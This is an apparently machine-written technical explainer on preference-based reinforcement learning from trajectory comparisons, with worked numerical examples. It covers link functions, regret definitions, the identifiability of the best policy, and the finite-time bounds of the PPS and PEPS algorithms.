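# Regret and query bounds for reinforcement learning from online trajectory comparisons

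## What is the learning problem, and what does regret measure?

In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns how good its behaviour is only from comparisons. The agent acts in an environment, and a judge looks at two records of its behaviour and reports which is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a numerical reward specified by a designer. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a good reward, and an agent that maximises a careless one can score well without doing what the designer wanted. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, add that people's absolute scores are noisy, differ in scale from person to person and are expensive to collect, while comparisons are easier to make and more consistent. But a comparison carries less information than a reward. Anyone who knows the rewards can work out the preferences, but the reverse does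 not hold. This led Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, to ask whether learning from human feedback (the "HF" of the title) is a harder problem.

Experiments on learning from trajectory comparisons came before regret guarantees. In 2014 Róbert Busa-Fekete and colleagues published an evolutionary search over policies that ranked candidates by comparing the trajectories they produced. According to the review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024), methods of this kind need many comparisons because the result of comparing two policies cannot be reused for others. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a deep neural network to predict people's choices between short segments of behaviour, then used its output as the reward for a standard learning algorithm on Atari games and simulated robots. *Dueling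 Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gave the first regret guarantee, but it was asymptotic, so it did not bound regret after any particular number of rounds. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) then gave finite-time bounds.

### The environment and the protocol

The environment is an episodic Markov decision process with a set of states, a set of actions and a table of transition probabilities. Each episode starts in the same state s₁ and lasts H steps. At step h the agent picks an action aₕ, and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the step, the current state and the action. The sequence τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H) is the trajectory. A policy π is a rule, possibly random, that chooses each action from the current state or from the whole history so far.

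The standard model assumes that the judge has a reward function r in mind, which the agent never sees. Usually r assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each state and action, and the return r(τ) is the sum of these numbers along the trajectory. The value V(π) of a policy is its expected return, averaged over the random transitions and any randomness in the policy. V⋆ denotes the highest value of any policy. Pacchiano and colleagues allow a more general judge, who scores the trajectory as a whole. The best policy may then need memory. For example, if the judge wants a robot to visit both the kitchen and the hall, the best turn at a junction depends on which room the robot has already visited.

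Learning proceeds in T rounds. In round t the learner chooses two policies, πₜ and πₜ′, and runs each for one episode. The judge then returns one bit, 1 if it prefers the first trajectory and 0 if it prefers the second. In some versions the learner may also decline to ask. With episodes of H = 100 steps, a thousand rounds produce 200,000 steps of interaction and at most 1,000 bits about quality. The learner can still use the states it observes to estimate unknown transition probabilities without the judge. Wang and colleagues require every trajectory in a comparison to come from an actual run. A learner that could invent trajectories might ask very informative questions, but a person may have no sensible answer if the behaviour could never occur.

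### From returns to a preference

Judges make mistakes, and the model makes mistakes more likely when two trajectories are close in quality. The comparison oracle is the rule

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)),

where the link function σ turns a difference in returns into a probability. It increases with the difference, and it satisfies σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, so that swapping the two trajectories merely swaps the probabilities. Equal returns give a fair coin flip.

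Two links are common in the literature. The logistic link, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), gives the Bradley–Terry model. The linear link, σ(x) = (1 + x)/2, gives valid probabilities only for differences between −1 and 1, so it suits returns scaled between 0 and 1.

| Difference in return | Logistic link | Linear link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.550 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.000 |
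| 2 | 0.881 | outside its range |
| 5 | 0.993 | outside its range |

The second row shows how little one bit can reveal. Suppose the learner could repeatedly show the judge the same two trajectories, 0.1 apart, and get independent answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,000 comparisons are enough to distinguish a win rate of 0.525 from 0.5 with 95% confidence. Under the linear link, about 740 are enough.

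These counts depend on the slope of the link, because a steeper link turns the same difference in return into a larger difference in win rate. The minimum slope α is the smallest derivative of σ over the return differences that can occur. For the linear link it is 1/2. For the logistic link it is about 0.197 with returns between 0 and 1, but only 0.0066 with returns between 0 and 5, because the curve flattens out once one trajectory is far better than the other. Most of the bounds in this field contain a power of 1/α. Notation varies between papers. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, write κ for the inverse of the minimum slope, whereas Deb and colleagues write κ for the minimum slope itself.

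The learner can estimate differences in return from the oracle's answers, but no amount of data can recover the absolute level of the returns. Adding 10 to every trajectory's return would leave every comparison probability unchanged. The learner doesn't need the absolute level to find the best policy, which depends only on differences, though other conditions on the link function do matter for finding it.

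### Regret over both policies

Regret adds up what the learner loses by playing anything other than the best policy. Both policies in a round count:

Reg(T) = Σₜ [2V⋆ − V(πₜ) − V(πₜ′)].

If the best value in a round is 0.9 and the learner plays policies worth 0.7 and 0.8, the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.1, and the round adds 0.3 to the regret. This quantity, sometimes called score regret, uses expected returns, so an unlucky trajectory from an excellent policy does not increase it. The learner never sees a return, so it cannot observe its regret. Regret is instead used in the analysis, where a theorem bounds it for every environment in some class.

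Papers define regret differently, which changes the constants in their bounds. Wu and Sun use the sum above. Pacchiano et al. and Deb et al. average the two shortfalls, so the same round adds 0.15 to the regret. Novoseller et al. add both shortfalls in full, but their T counts time steps, so it corresponds to T/(2H) rounds. With H = 50, a million time steps are 10,000 rounds, and a bound proportional to the square root of the number of time steps looks ten times larger than the same bound in rounds.

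Regret counts both policies in each pair, so it grows linearly in T if the learner compares every policy with the same suboptimal reference. Suppose the reference has value 0.4 and V⋆ = 0.9. Even if the other policy is optimal from the first round, each round adds 0.5, and the regret after 10,000 rounds is at least 5,000. A good learner must therefore improve both policies. Wu and Sun do this by comparing each new policy with the one from the previous round. The second policy's regret is then the first policy's regret delayed by one round, so the total is about twice what one policy incurs.

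This problem comes from how regret is defined, and other definitions avoid it. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares every trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy but counts regret only for the other policy, measured by its chance of beating the reference. With an accurate judge, this regret grows as √T. *On Weak Regret Analysis for Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Carpentier and colleagues) studies weak regret, which is zero whenever at least one of the two options is the best. Weak regret suits a shopper who sees two recommendations and takes the better one, but it fits poorly when both trajectories have real consequences, as when a robot carries out both.

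Learning from comparisons adds a difficulty that ordinary reinforcement learning does not have. The regret in a round depends on the sum of the two trajectories' values, while the judge's answer depends only on the difference between the trajectories. If the learner submits two nearly identical bad trajectories, it incurs high regret and learns almost nothing. According to Novoseller and colleagues, this mismatch is why standard proofs for linear bandits do not apply here, since those proofs assume that the learner gets information about every option that contributes to its regret.

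### Regret in win probabilities

Some authors measure the shortfall in probabilities of winning. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, consider the probability W(π, π′) that a trajectory from π beats one from π′, averaged over the trajectories that both policies may produce. If π⋆ is a policy that wins at least half the time against every other, the preference regret is

Σₜ [W(π⋆, πₜ) + W(π⋆, πₜ′) − 1].

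No reward function appears in it, so the definition still makes sense for judges whose choices no reward explains.

Pacchiano and colleagues also define a preference regret, but they apply the link to the difference in expected returns and halve the result. Without the halving, the preference regret for the round with values 0.7 and 0.8 is 0.550 + 0.525 − 1 = 0.075 under the logistic link and 0.15 under the linear one. Under this definition, preference regret and score regret stay within constant factors of each other. A shortfall of x in return raises the best policy's win probability above one half by at least αx, so score regret is at most preference regret divided by α. For the logistic link and shortfalls below 1, they prove that preference regret is between about 0.13 and 0.5 times score regret.

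Averaging over trajectories before or after applying the logistic link can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose policy A always produces a return of 1, while policy B produces 0 in 80% of episodes and 10 in the rest, for a mean of 2. B has lower score regret, and applying the logistic link to the means gives it a win probability of σ(2 − 1) = 0.731. But if the link is applied to each pair of trajectories and then averaged, B beats A with probability 0.8 × 0.269 + 0.2 × 0.9999, or about 0.415. A learner with low regret in the sense of Chen and colleagues would therefore settle on A, which has half the expected return. This conflict cannot arise under the linear link, because averaging before or after the link gives the same number.

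### What a √T bound means

Most results in the field take the form Reg(T) ≤ C√T, up to logarithmic factors, where the constant C depends on H, on α and on the size of the problem. The average loss per round is then at most C/√T, which shrinks to zero as T grows. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. For C = 10, the total loss is at most 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.1 per round. After a million rounds, the total is at most 10,000, an average of 0.01.

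The constant C in a regret bound of C√T determines when the bound becomes informative. With returns between 0 and 1, regret grows by at most 2 per round, so the bound tells us nothing new until T exceeds C²/4. That threshold is 25 rounds for C = 10 and 250,000 rounds for C = 1,000.

A rough calculation explains the square root. Telling apart two policies whose values differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² comparisons, each adding about Δ of regret, for a total near 1/Δ. Large gaps add little regret because the learner detects them early. Gaps much smaller than 1/√T cannot be reliably detected within T rounds, but they add less than √T in total. The worst case is Δ close to 1/√T, where the learner's regret is about √T whatever it does. For rewards that are linear in d features, Pacchiano and colleagues cite a matching limit from linear bandits, which, carried over to comparisons, rules out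 worst-case regret below the order of d√T.

### Counting episodes and comparisons

Regret adds up the learner's shortfall in every poor episode during learning. If only the final policy matters, a better measure is sample complexity, the number of episodes the learner needs to find a policy within ε of the best. Query complexity is the number of comparisons it requests from the judge. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) stress in their survey of the bandit case, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, that these measures count every comparison equally, however bad its options. Under them, comparing trajectories with a fixed reference is therefore harmless, even if the reference is poor. Wang and colleagues compare other trajectories with a single one from a random policy, and their guarantees cover only the numbers of episodes and queries.

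The appropriate measure depends on which resources are scarce. Novoseller and colleagues have in mind adaptive experiments and robots working with people, where running a trajectory takes as many resources as asking about it. In a fast simulator, episodes take little time to run, but the judge's time is scarce. Wu and Sun cite InstructGPT, a language model whose training used only about 30,000 items of human feedback. Their learner decides in each round whether to request a comparison, and it incurs regret either way.

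A bound on one measure often yields a bound on another. Suppose regret after T rounds is at most C√T, and we draw a policy at random from the 2T that the learner played. On average, its value is at most C/(2√T) below that of the best policy. This gap is at most ε after C²/(4ε²) rounds. With C = 50 and ε = 0.05, that is 250,000 rounds, or half a million episodes.

The opposite conversion, from finding a good policy to achieving low regret, gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose a learner explores for a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², finds a policy within ε of the best, and then plays it against itself. Each exploration round may add up to 2 to the regret, and each later round up to 2ε. With the best choice of ε, which balances these two contributions, the total grows as T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T. The loss disappears if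 the learner can identify the best option exactly, because the later rounds then add no regret.

### One step and many steps

When H = 1 and there is a single starting state, an episode is one action, and the problem becomes the dueling bandit. Yue, Broder and colleagues posed this problem in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, where a learner chooses among K options, or arms, and sees only noisy comparisons between pairs. The usual regret, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues give it, is the average amount by which the best arm's win probability against each chosen arm exceeds one half. It is zero only when the learner plays the best arm against itself, and the learner gets no information from that duel because the outcome is a coin flip.

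Longer episodes are different because the learner chooses policies but the judge sees trajectories, which also depend on random transitions. A good policy can therefore produce a poor trajectory and lose to a worse policy. This randomness also helps slightly, because two runs of the same policy may differ, and comparing them can then reveal something about the reward.

Each comparison also gives the learner only one bit of feedback on trajectories of H decisions. Novoseller and colleagues describe each trajectory by how often it visits each state-action pair, so the judge's answer depends on the difference between two lists of counts. If two trajectories of 50 steps differ only in the last action, the answer gives direct information about that action. If they differ at every step, the answer reflects only the difference between two sums of 50 rewards, and the learner needs many overlapping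 comparisons to work out which steps account for the preferences.

Exploration also becomes harder. A bandit learner can try any arm immediately, but an agent in a decision process can reach some states only through a long sequence of correct actions. In a 20-step corridor with two actions at each step, where any wrong action leads out, an agent acting at random reaches the end about once in a million episodes. Until it does, the judge cannot compare a trajectory that reaches the end with one that doesn't.

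A learner could in principle ignore this structure and treat each policy as one arm of a dueling bandit. But an environment with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps already has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) deterministic policies, even counting only those that choose actions based on just the current state and step.

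## When do trajectory comparisons reveal the best policy?

In some learning problems, no number of comparisons can reveal the best policy. To distinguish these from problems that just take a long time, suppose the learner knows every transition probability and the exact probability that the judge prefers any trajectory to any other. If two reward functions fit all this information but have different best policies, no algorithm can reliably find the best one.

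### What a known link reveals

A learner that knows the link function can invert it if it is strictly increasing. Under the logistic link, a win probability p corresponds to a return difference of ln(p/(1 − p)), so a trajectory that wins 73.1% of the time has a return higher by 1. The learner picks any trajectory τ₀ as a reference and computes r(τ) − r(τ₀) for all the others. Averaging these differences over the trajectories that a policy π produces gives V(π) − r(τ₀). The unknown r(τ₀) shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so the policy with the highest average is best.

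Win probabilities estimated from finitely many answers contain errors, and inverting the link magnifies these errors by up to a factor of 1/α. Wang and colleagues show that m comparisons of a trajectory with τ₀ are enough to estimate the difference in their returns to within (2/α)√(ln(2/δ)/m), with probability at least 1 − δ. For the logistic link and returns between 0 and 1, about 38,000 comparisons are enough by this formula to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence.

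Comparisons of whole trajectories do not determine how the return divides into rewards for single steps. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, under the logistic link, reward functions that give the same comparison probabilities can differ only by potential shaping, apart from rewards on transitions that the agent can never reach. Without discounting, potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, with Φ = 0 once the episode ends, and adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every step's reward. Along a trajectory, the added terms sum to −Φ(s₁), which is the same for all trajectories, so the best policy does not change.

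Adding a constant to every step's reward also leaves the best policy unchanged here, but only because every episode lasts H steps. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes it +1, and the best policy then avoids the goal. Yet a judge who compares segments of equal length gives the same answers under both rewards.

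### Why a perfect judge reveals less

A judge who never makes mistakes gives the learner less information than one who makes mistakes according to a known link. The perfect judge's link jumps from 0 to 1 when the difference in return crosses zero. Wang and colleagues use this link to show that comparisons can fail to determine the best policy when the link has no minimum slope. In their example, action b always leads to outcome s₂, while action a leads to s₁ or s₃ with equal probability. The judge always prefers s₁ to s₂ and s₂ to s₃. These answers fit returns of 0.5, 0 and −1 for s₁, s₂ and s₃, but they also fit returns of 1, 0 and −0.5. Action b has an expected return of 0 in both cases, while a has −0.25 in the first and 0.25 in the second, so b is best in the first case and a in the second.

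Knox and colleagues give a similar example with a safe action that returns 0 and a risky one that returns either −10 or a prize, with equal probability. The risky action is better if the prize exceeds 10, but the judge ranks the three outcomes the same way whether the prize is 9 or 11. Evaluating a gamble requires knowing the distances between outcomes as well as their order. When the judge makes logistic mistakes, the error rates reveal those distances, because the judge errs more often when two returns are close.

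Identification does not require a positive minimum slope. The link σ(x) = (1 + x³)/2, for differences between −1 and 1, has slope zero at x = 0 but is strictly increasing, so a learner with exact probabilities could invert it. Learning from finite data is extremely slow, however, because a difference of 0.1 raises the win rate by only 0.0005, compared with 0.05 under the linear link. Detecting that difference takes about 7.4 million comparisons instead of 740. The assumption α > 0 rules out such links and makes it possible to bound the number of comparisons.

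When transitions are deterministic, the order of complete trajectories is enough to find the best policy, because the agent can follow the best trajectory. The order of shorter segments may not be enough. Suppose an agent can leave a maze in one step with a reward of −2, or take a longer route of two steps with equal rewards. A perfect judge who compares single steps prefers each step of the longer route to the exit step, whether the reward for each is −0.5 or −1.5. But the longer route's total reward is −1 in the first case and −3 in the second, so it is the better choice only in the first. Knox and colleagues construct examples of this kind for segments of any fixed length.

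### When the learner does not know the link

The judge's mistakes help only if the learner knows the link, which is how their frequency depends on the difference in returns. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be indeterminate even if the learner has narrowed the link down to two candidates. In their example, s₁ beats s₂ with probability 0.7, s₂ beats s₃ with probability 0.8, and s₁ beats s₃ with probability 0.903. One candidate is the logistic link, under which these probabilities imply returns of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. The other has slope 1 for differences up to 0.3 and slope 0.516 beyond that, and under it the same probabilities imply returns of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

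Now let action b lead to s₂, and let action a lead to s₁ with probability 0.61 and to s₃ with probability 0.39. The expected return of a is −0.024 under the logistic link and 0.005 under the other, while b returns 0 under both. The best action is therefore b under the logistic link and a under the other. (The printed proof swaps the probabilities 0.61 and 0.39, which would make b best in both cases.)

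The two links imply different best actions only if a's chance of reaching s₁ lies between 0.600 and 0.621, and the wrong choice then loses little return. If the learner knows only that the link is increasing, the break-even chance could lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1, because the probabilities show that s₁ is closer to s₂ than s₂ is to s₃, but not by how much. Additional outcomes can narrow this range. If s₁ beats a fourth outcome exactly as often as that outcome beats s₃, the fourth return lies halfway between the other two under every strictly increasing link. The learner doesn't need to know the scale of an otherwise known link, because multiplying all returns by a positive number doesn't change the best policy.

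### Winning more often and earning more

When transitions are random, the policy whose trajectories win most often may not have the highest expected return, so a learner that looks for that policy to avoid estimating returns may choose the wrong one. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues) gives an example in which the judge always prefers the trajectory with the higher return. One policy returns 1 in 10% of episodes and 0 in the rest, while another always returns 0.01. The first has ten times the expected return but wins only 10% of comparisons.

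Xu and colleagues also prove that a perfect judge's preferences between policies can form a cycle. Suppose policy A returns 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.01 otherwise, B always returns 0.02, and C returns 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. B beats A in 80% of comparisons, C beats B in 60%, and A beats C in 52%. Each policy loses to another more often than not, so the win rates don't identify a unique best policy among the three, even though C has the highest expected return, 0.3. A random mixture of policies can still be a von Neumann winner, which wins at least half the time against any alternative, but it doesn't necessarily maximise expected return.

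Such conflicts also occur when the judge makes logistic mistakes, as an earlier example showed, and they depend on the scale of the returns. Suppose a safe policy always returns 3, while a risky policy returns 0 with probability 0.6 and 12 with probability 0.4. The risky policy is better on average, with an expected return of 4.8, but its probability of winning a comparison is

0.6 × σ(−3) + 0.4 × σ(9) = 0.6 × 0.047 + 0.4 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.43.

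The judge almost always prefers a return of 12 to a return of 3, but would prefer a return of 6 to 3 about 95% of the time as well. The size of the large payoff therefore hardly affects the win rate. If we divide all returns by 3, the safe policy returns 1 and the risky one returns 0 or 4. The win rate becomes

0.6 × σ(−1) + 0.4 × σ(3) = 0.6 × 0.269 + 0.4 × 0.953 ≈ 0.54.

The risky policy now wins more often than it loses, although the ratio between the two expected returns has not changed.

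The learner can still find the better policy at the original scale if it keeps a separate record for each pair of trajectories. Against the safe trajectory, the trajectory with return 0 wins 4.7% of the time and the one with return 12 wins 99.99%. Inverting the link gives return differences of −3 and 9, and their weighted average, 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × 9 = 1.8, equals the difference in expected return. If the learner instead pools the outcomes before inverting the link, the overall win rate of 0.43 gives about −0.29, and the learner picks the wrong policy.

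Once the learner knows that the bad outcome is worse than the safe one by 3, it only has to check that the good outcome is better than the safe one by more than 4.5, and doesn't need to measure the difference of 9 precisely. At a difference of 4.5, the judge would prefer the safe trajectory about once in 91 comparisons. If the judge never prefers it in about 300 comparisons, the learner can rule out a difference of 4.5 or less with 95% confidence.

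Xu and colleagues assume that win rates and returns don't conflict. If one policy has a higher value than another, they assume its win probability exceeds one half by at least a fixed multiple of the difference in value. Their dueling bandit algorithms rely on this condition. The linear link satisfies it, and so do deterministic policies in an environment with deterministic transitions, where each policy produces a single trajectory. The safe and risky policies violate it at the original scale.

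### Comparing policies by their expected returns

In their preference regret, Pacchiano and colleagues define the probability that π₁ beats π₂ as σ(V(π₁) − V(π₂)). The policy with the higher value is therefore always the favourite, which avoids these conflicts. But this probability generally differs from the share of comparisons π₁ would win if the judge saw sampled trajectories.

| Returns in the example | Risky policy's win rate on sampled trajectories | Link applied to expected returns |
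|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 3 | 40.0% | 99.6% |
| Original | 42.8% | 85.8% |
| Divided by 3 | 54.2% | 64.6% |
| Divided by 30 | 51.5% | 51.5% |

The last row agrees to the precision shown because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero.

This definition keeps preference regret within constant factors of score regret, and the proof by Pacchiano and colleagues is short. Suppose the best policy's value exceeds that of a played policy by x, with x between 0 and 1. Its win probability exceeds one half by

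σ(x) − 1/2 = (eˣ − 1) / (2(eˣ + 1)).

Because eˣ − 1 is at least x and eˣ + 1 is at most e + 1, this excess is at least x/(2(e + 1)), or about 0.134x. A series expansion shows that it is at most x/2. Adding these inequalities over both policies and all rounds gives the result. The paper halves both regrets, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

The equivalence requires the returns to have a limited range. The paper assumes that the feature vectors and the reward's parameter vector have length at most 1, and the proof covers value gaps below 1. The same inequalities hold for gaps up to about 3.5. Beyond that, the lower bound fails because the excess win probability cannot exceed one half. For example, a policy with a value gap of 20 adds 20 to unhalved score regret but only about 0.5 to unhalved preference regret, a ratio of 0.025.

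The equivalence also depends on applying the link to expected returns. If the judge compares sampled trajectories instead, the equivalence can fail even when returns are small. Suppose a safe policy always returns 0.2 and a risky one returns 1 with probability 0.205 and 0 otherwise. The risky policy has the higher expected return, 0.205, but under the logistic link it wins only 49.93% of comparisons. A learner that chooses policies by win rate loses little here because the returns are small, but it loses far more in the earlier example, where the returns are 3, 0 and 12. If that example's two policies are the only ones available, always playing the safe policy against itself gives zero preference regret as Chen and colleagues define it, using sampled trajectories. Its score regret is 3.6 per round, or 36,000 after 10,000 rounds.

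This gap does not undermine the score-regret bounds of Pacchiano and colleagues, because their algorithm never treats a policy's observed win rate as σ(V(π₁) − V(π₂)). It uses the logistic link to fit the reward parameters to the judge's answers about individual trajectory pairs, and then computes expected returns.

A judge who compares groups of trajectories can bring the two definitions closer together. Skalse and colleagues show that if a judge could rank whole distributions of trajectories by expected return, the answers would determine the reward well enough to find the best policy, even if they contained no errors. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) approximates such a judge by having each policy produce a batch of D trajectories. The judge compares the average returns of the two batches through a link that the learner does not know. In the safe-and-risky example, under the logistic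 link, the risky policy wins 43% of comparisons of single trajectories, 63% with batches of two and 76% with batches of ten. As D grows, its win rate approaches 86%, the rate the link gives for the expected returns.

Zhang and Ying's algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, then asks for several comparisons between batches of D trajectories from the old and new policies. It moves the parameters in that direction if the new policy wins a majority vote, and in the opposite direction otherwise. The vote estimates only the sign of the difference in value, so the algorithm doesn't need to invert the link function. For returns between 0 and H, the vote may fail to identify the better policy when the values differ by less than an amount of order H/√D, ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing this limit tenfold takes 100 times as many trajectories per batch, and Zhang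 and Ying acknowledge that people may struggle to judge the average of a large batch. The algorithm is also guaranteed only to approach a point where small parameter changes barely affect the value, which may be a local optimum rather than the best policy.

Zhang and Ying also tested how much a wrong link matters on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They compared their method with the one in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024), which inverts an assumed link, here the logistic one. When the judge switched from a logistic to a linear link, the older method's average return fell from 1,734 to 1,346, while the new method's fell from 1,589 to 1,542. Both methods compared single trajectories instead of batches. The robot's transitions are mostly deterministic, so the experiment hardly tests the conflict between win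 rates and expected returns.

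## Can dueling bandit algorithms be used inside a Markov decision process?

Xu and colleagues run a dueling bandit algorithm at each state of a Markov decision process, with the available actions as the options. In 2020, this method gave the first finite-time bounds for learning from trajectory comparisons. Their learner doesn't fit a reward model or invert the link function. It only identifies which action wins more often, and they assume that this action also has the higher value.

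The bounds cover sample complexity and query complexity, not regret. S counts states over the whole episode, so if the same M states can occur at each of H steps, S = MH. The bounds assume that the best policy's expected return from any state is at most 1. The judge also has to compare partial trajectories that start from the same state at the same step.

### What the judge's preferences must satisfy

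Write W_s and V_s for the win probability and the value when trajectories start from state s. The main assumption is that, for some constant C₀ > 0, whenever π has the higher value from s,

W_s(π, π′) − 1/2 ≥ C₀ [V_s(π) − V_s(π′)].

The proofs use this inequality to convert an error in win probability into an error in value. For example, if C₀ = 1/2 and an action wins at least 49% of comparisons against every alternative, its value is within 0.02 of the best. The inequality holds with C₀ = 1/2 for the linear link, and with C₀ = α for any link with minimum slope α when transitions are deterministic. With random transitions and a logistic link, it can fail, as it does for the safe and risky policies described earlier.

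Xu and colleagues presented this work at NeurIPS, whose reviewers called the assumption very strong and asked what happens when it holds only approximately. The proof gives a partial answer. If the left side falls short of the right by at most η, and the bandit algorithm still returns an action that nearly ties with or beats every other, then each choice of action loses at most an extra η/C₀ in value, and the final policy loses at most an extra Hη/C₀. With H = 5, C₀ = 1/2 and η = 0.01, the extra loss for the final policy is at most 0.1.

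Two further conditions keep the number of comparisons low when there are many actions. Suppose A beats B in 55% of comparisons and B beats C in 60%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 60% of the time, the larger of the two rates. The stochastic triangle inequality limits A's win rate against C to 65%, because its margin over 50% can't exceed the sum of the other two margins, 5 and 10 points. According to *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017), finding the best of K actions takes on the order of K² comparisons if nothing constrains the win rates. *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* (Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues, 2017) shows that strong transitivity alone reduces this to the order of K. Its algorithm, OPT-Maximize, needs a target accuracy before it starts.

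*Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) introduces Beat-the-Mean, an algorithm that can run without a target accuracy but whose analysis also uses the triangle inequality. The algorithm compares each option with randomly chosen other options and discards the worst performer once the evidence is clear. The triangle inequality guarantees that the best option's average win rate exceeds the worst option's by at least the margin in a direct duel between the two.

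Real preferences can violate strong transitivity. When Yue and Joachims compared six ranking functions for a search engine, one function beat a second 55% of the time, and the second beat a third 56% of the time, but the first beat the third only 54% of the time. Their algorithm tolerates such violations if the first function's margin over the third, multiplied by some γ ≥ 1, is at least as large as each of the other two margins. Its bound on the number of comparisons grows as γ⁶. For these data, γ = 1.5, so γ⁶ is about 11.

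### With a simulator

Suppose the learner has a simulator that can start from any state. Preference-based Policy Search (PPS) begins with the states at the last step and works backwards. At each state, the bandit algorithm repeatedly selects two actions. The simulator runs one trajectory for each, taking the selected action first and then following the policy already learned for later steps. The judge compares the two trajectories. When the bandit algorithm finishes, the learner stores the action it returns.

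Each bandit algorithm has to find an action whose value is within ε/H of the best, given the policy that follows. This is enough to make the learned policy's value within ε of optimal. If a policy makes optimal choices for the first h steps and learned choices afterwards, reducing h by one changes only the choice at step h, which loses at most ε/H. Reducing h from H to 0 turns the optimal policy into the learned one in H such changes, so the total loss is at most ε.

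By the main assumption, an accuracy of ε/H in value corresponds to C₀ε/H in win probability. OPT-Maximize needs about A/(C₀ε/H)² comparisons to reach this accuracy at one state. If C₀ is treated as a constant, PPS needs on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons for S states, up to a factor log(S/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Each comparison takes at most 2H simulator steps, so the total is on the order of H³SA/ε² steps.

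A small example has five steps with four states at each, two actions, the linear link, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The allowed loss at each state is 0.02 in value, or 0.01 in win probability. With only two actions, a majority vote can replace the bandit algorithm. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 30,000 comparisons keep the chance of a wrong choice at one state below 1 in 400. All 20 states take about 600,000 comparisons and 3.6 million simulator steps.

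### Without a simulator

Without a simulator, the agent must reach a state before it can try actions there. Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS) creates an artificial reward of 1 for reaching a chosen target state and 0 everywhere else. The learner can compute this reward itself, so it can use an ordinary reward-based algorithm to learn how to get there. Xu and colleagues use EULER, which Andrea Zanette and Emma Brunskill published in 2019. For each target, again starting from the last step, PEPS works as follows:

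1. EULER computes a policy for reaching the target, and the agent follows it up to the target's step.
2. If the agent has reached the target, it takes one of the two actions that the bandit algorithm has selected, then follows the policy already learned for later steps.
3. The next time the agent reaches the target, it takes the other action, and the judge compares the two partial trajectories.
4. The learner stores the bandit algorithm's choice when that algorithm finishes or when the N₀ episodes allotted to the target run out.

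Some states are too hard to reach to be worth learning about. Let μ(s) be the highest probability with which any policy reaches state s. The proof ignores states where μ(s) is below ε/(2S), which is 0.0025 in the small case. Choosing badly at all of these states loses at most ε/2 in total, because the return from any state is at most 1. EULER is guaranteed to reach every other state at least μ(s)N₀/2 times, as long as N₀ is at least of order S³AH²/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

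Xu and colleagues analyse two stopping rules. Under the fixed-accuracy rule, the bandit algorithm at each state stops once its choice is within order ε/H of the best. This rule needs no more comparisons than PPS, but a state just above the threshold may be reached only once in hundreds of episodes, which increases the number of episodes by a factor of 1/ε.

Under the full-budget rule, the learner uses all N₀ episodes for every target, so its choices are more accurate at states that are easier to reach. The required accuracy at state s is ε/(2√(μ(s)SH)), which in the small case is 0.005 for a state the agent can always reach and 0.05 for one it can reach in at most 1% of episodes. Larger errors are acceptable at rarely visited states because they affect few episodes.

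| Algorithm | Interaction | Comparisons | Small case: interaction | Small case: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPS | H³SA/ε² simulator steps | H²SA/ε² | 500,000 steps | 100,000 |
| PEPS, fixed accuracy | H²S²A/ε³ + S⁴AH²/ε episodes | H²SA/ε² | 100 million episodes | 100,000 |
| PEPS, full budget | HS²A/ε² + S⁴AH²/ε episodes | HS²A/ε² | 80.4 million episodes | 400,000 |

In the small case, the full-budget rule reduces the total number of episodes by about 20%, because the term S⁴AH²/ε, which comes from learning to reach the states, contributes 80 million episodes under both rules. Xu and colleagues compare only the terms with the highest power of 1/ε, and by that comparison the full-budget rule needs fewer episodes by a factor of H/ε, or 50 in the small case. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The full bound multiplies the S⁴AH²/ε term by the cube of a logarithm, which raises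 it to about 95 billion episodes.

The theorem's comparison count for the full-budget rule, HS²A/ε², needs a small correction because the proof bounds the number of comparisons by the number of episodes, which also includes a term S⁴AH²/ε. Stopping the comparisons at each state after about HSA/ε² would restore the stated count. A two-phase variant, PEPS2, avoids the problem by first learning how to reach each state and estimating how often it succeeds. It then sets each state's accuracy in advance, so it works with any suitable bandit algorithm. The estimates take about S³/ε² more episodes.

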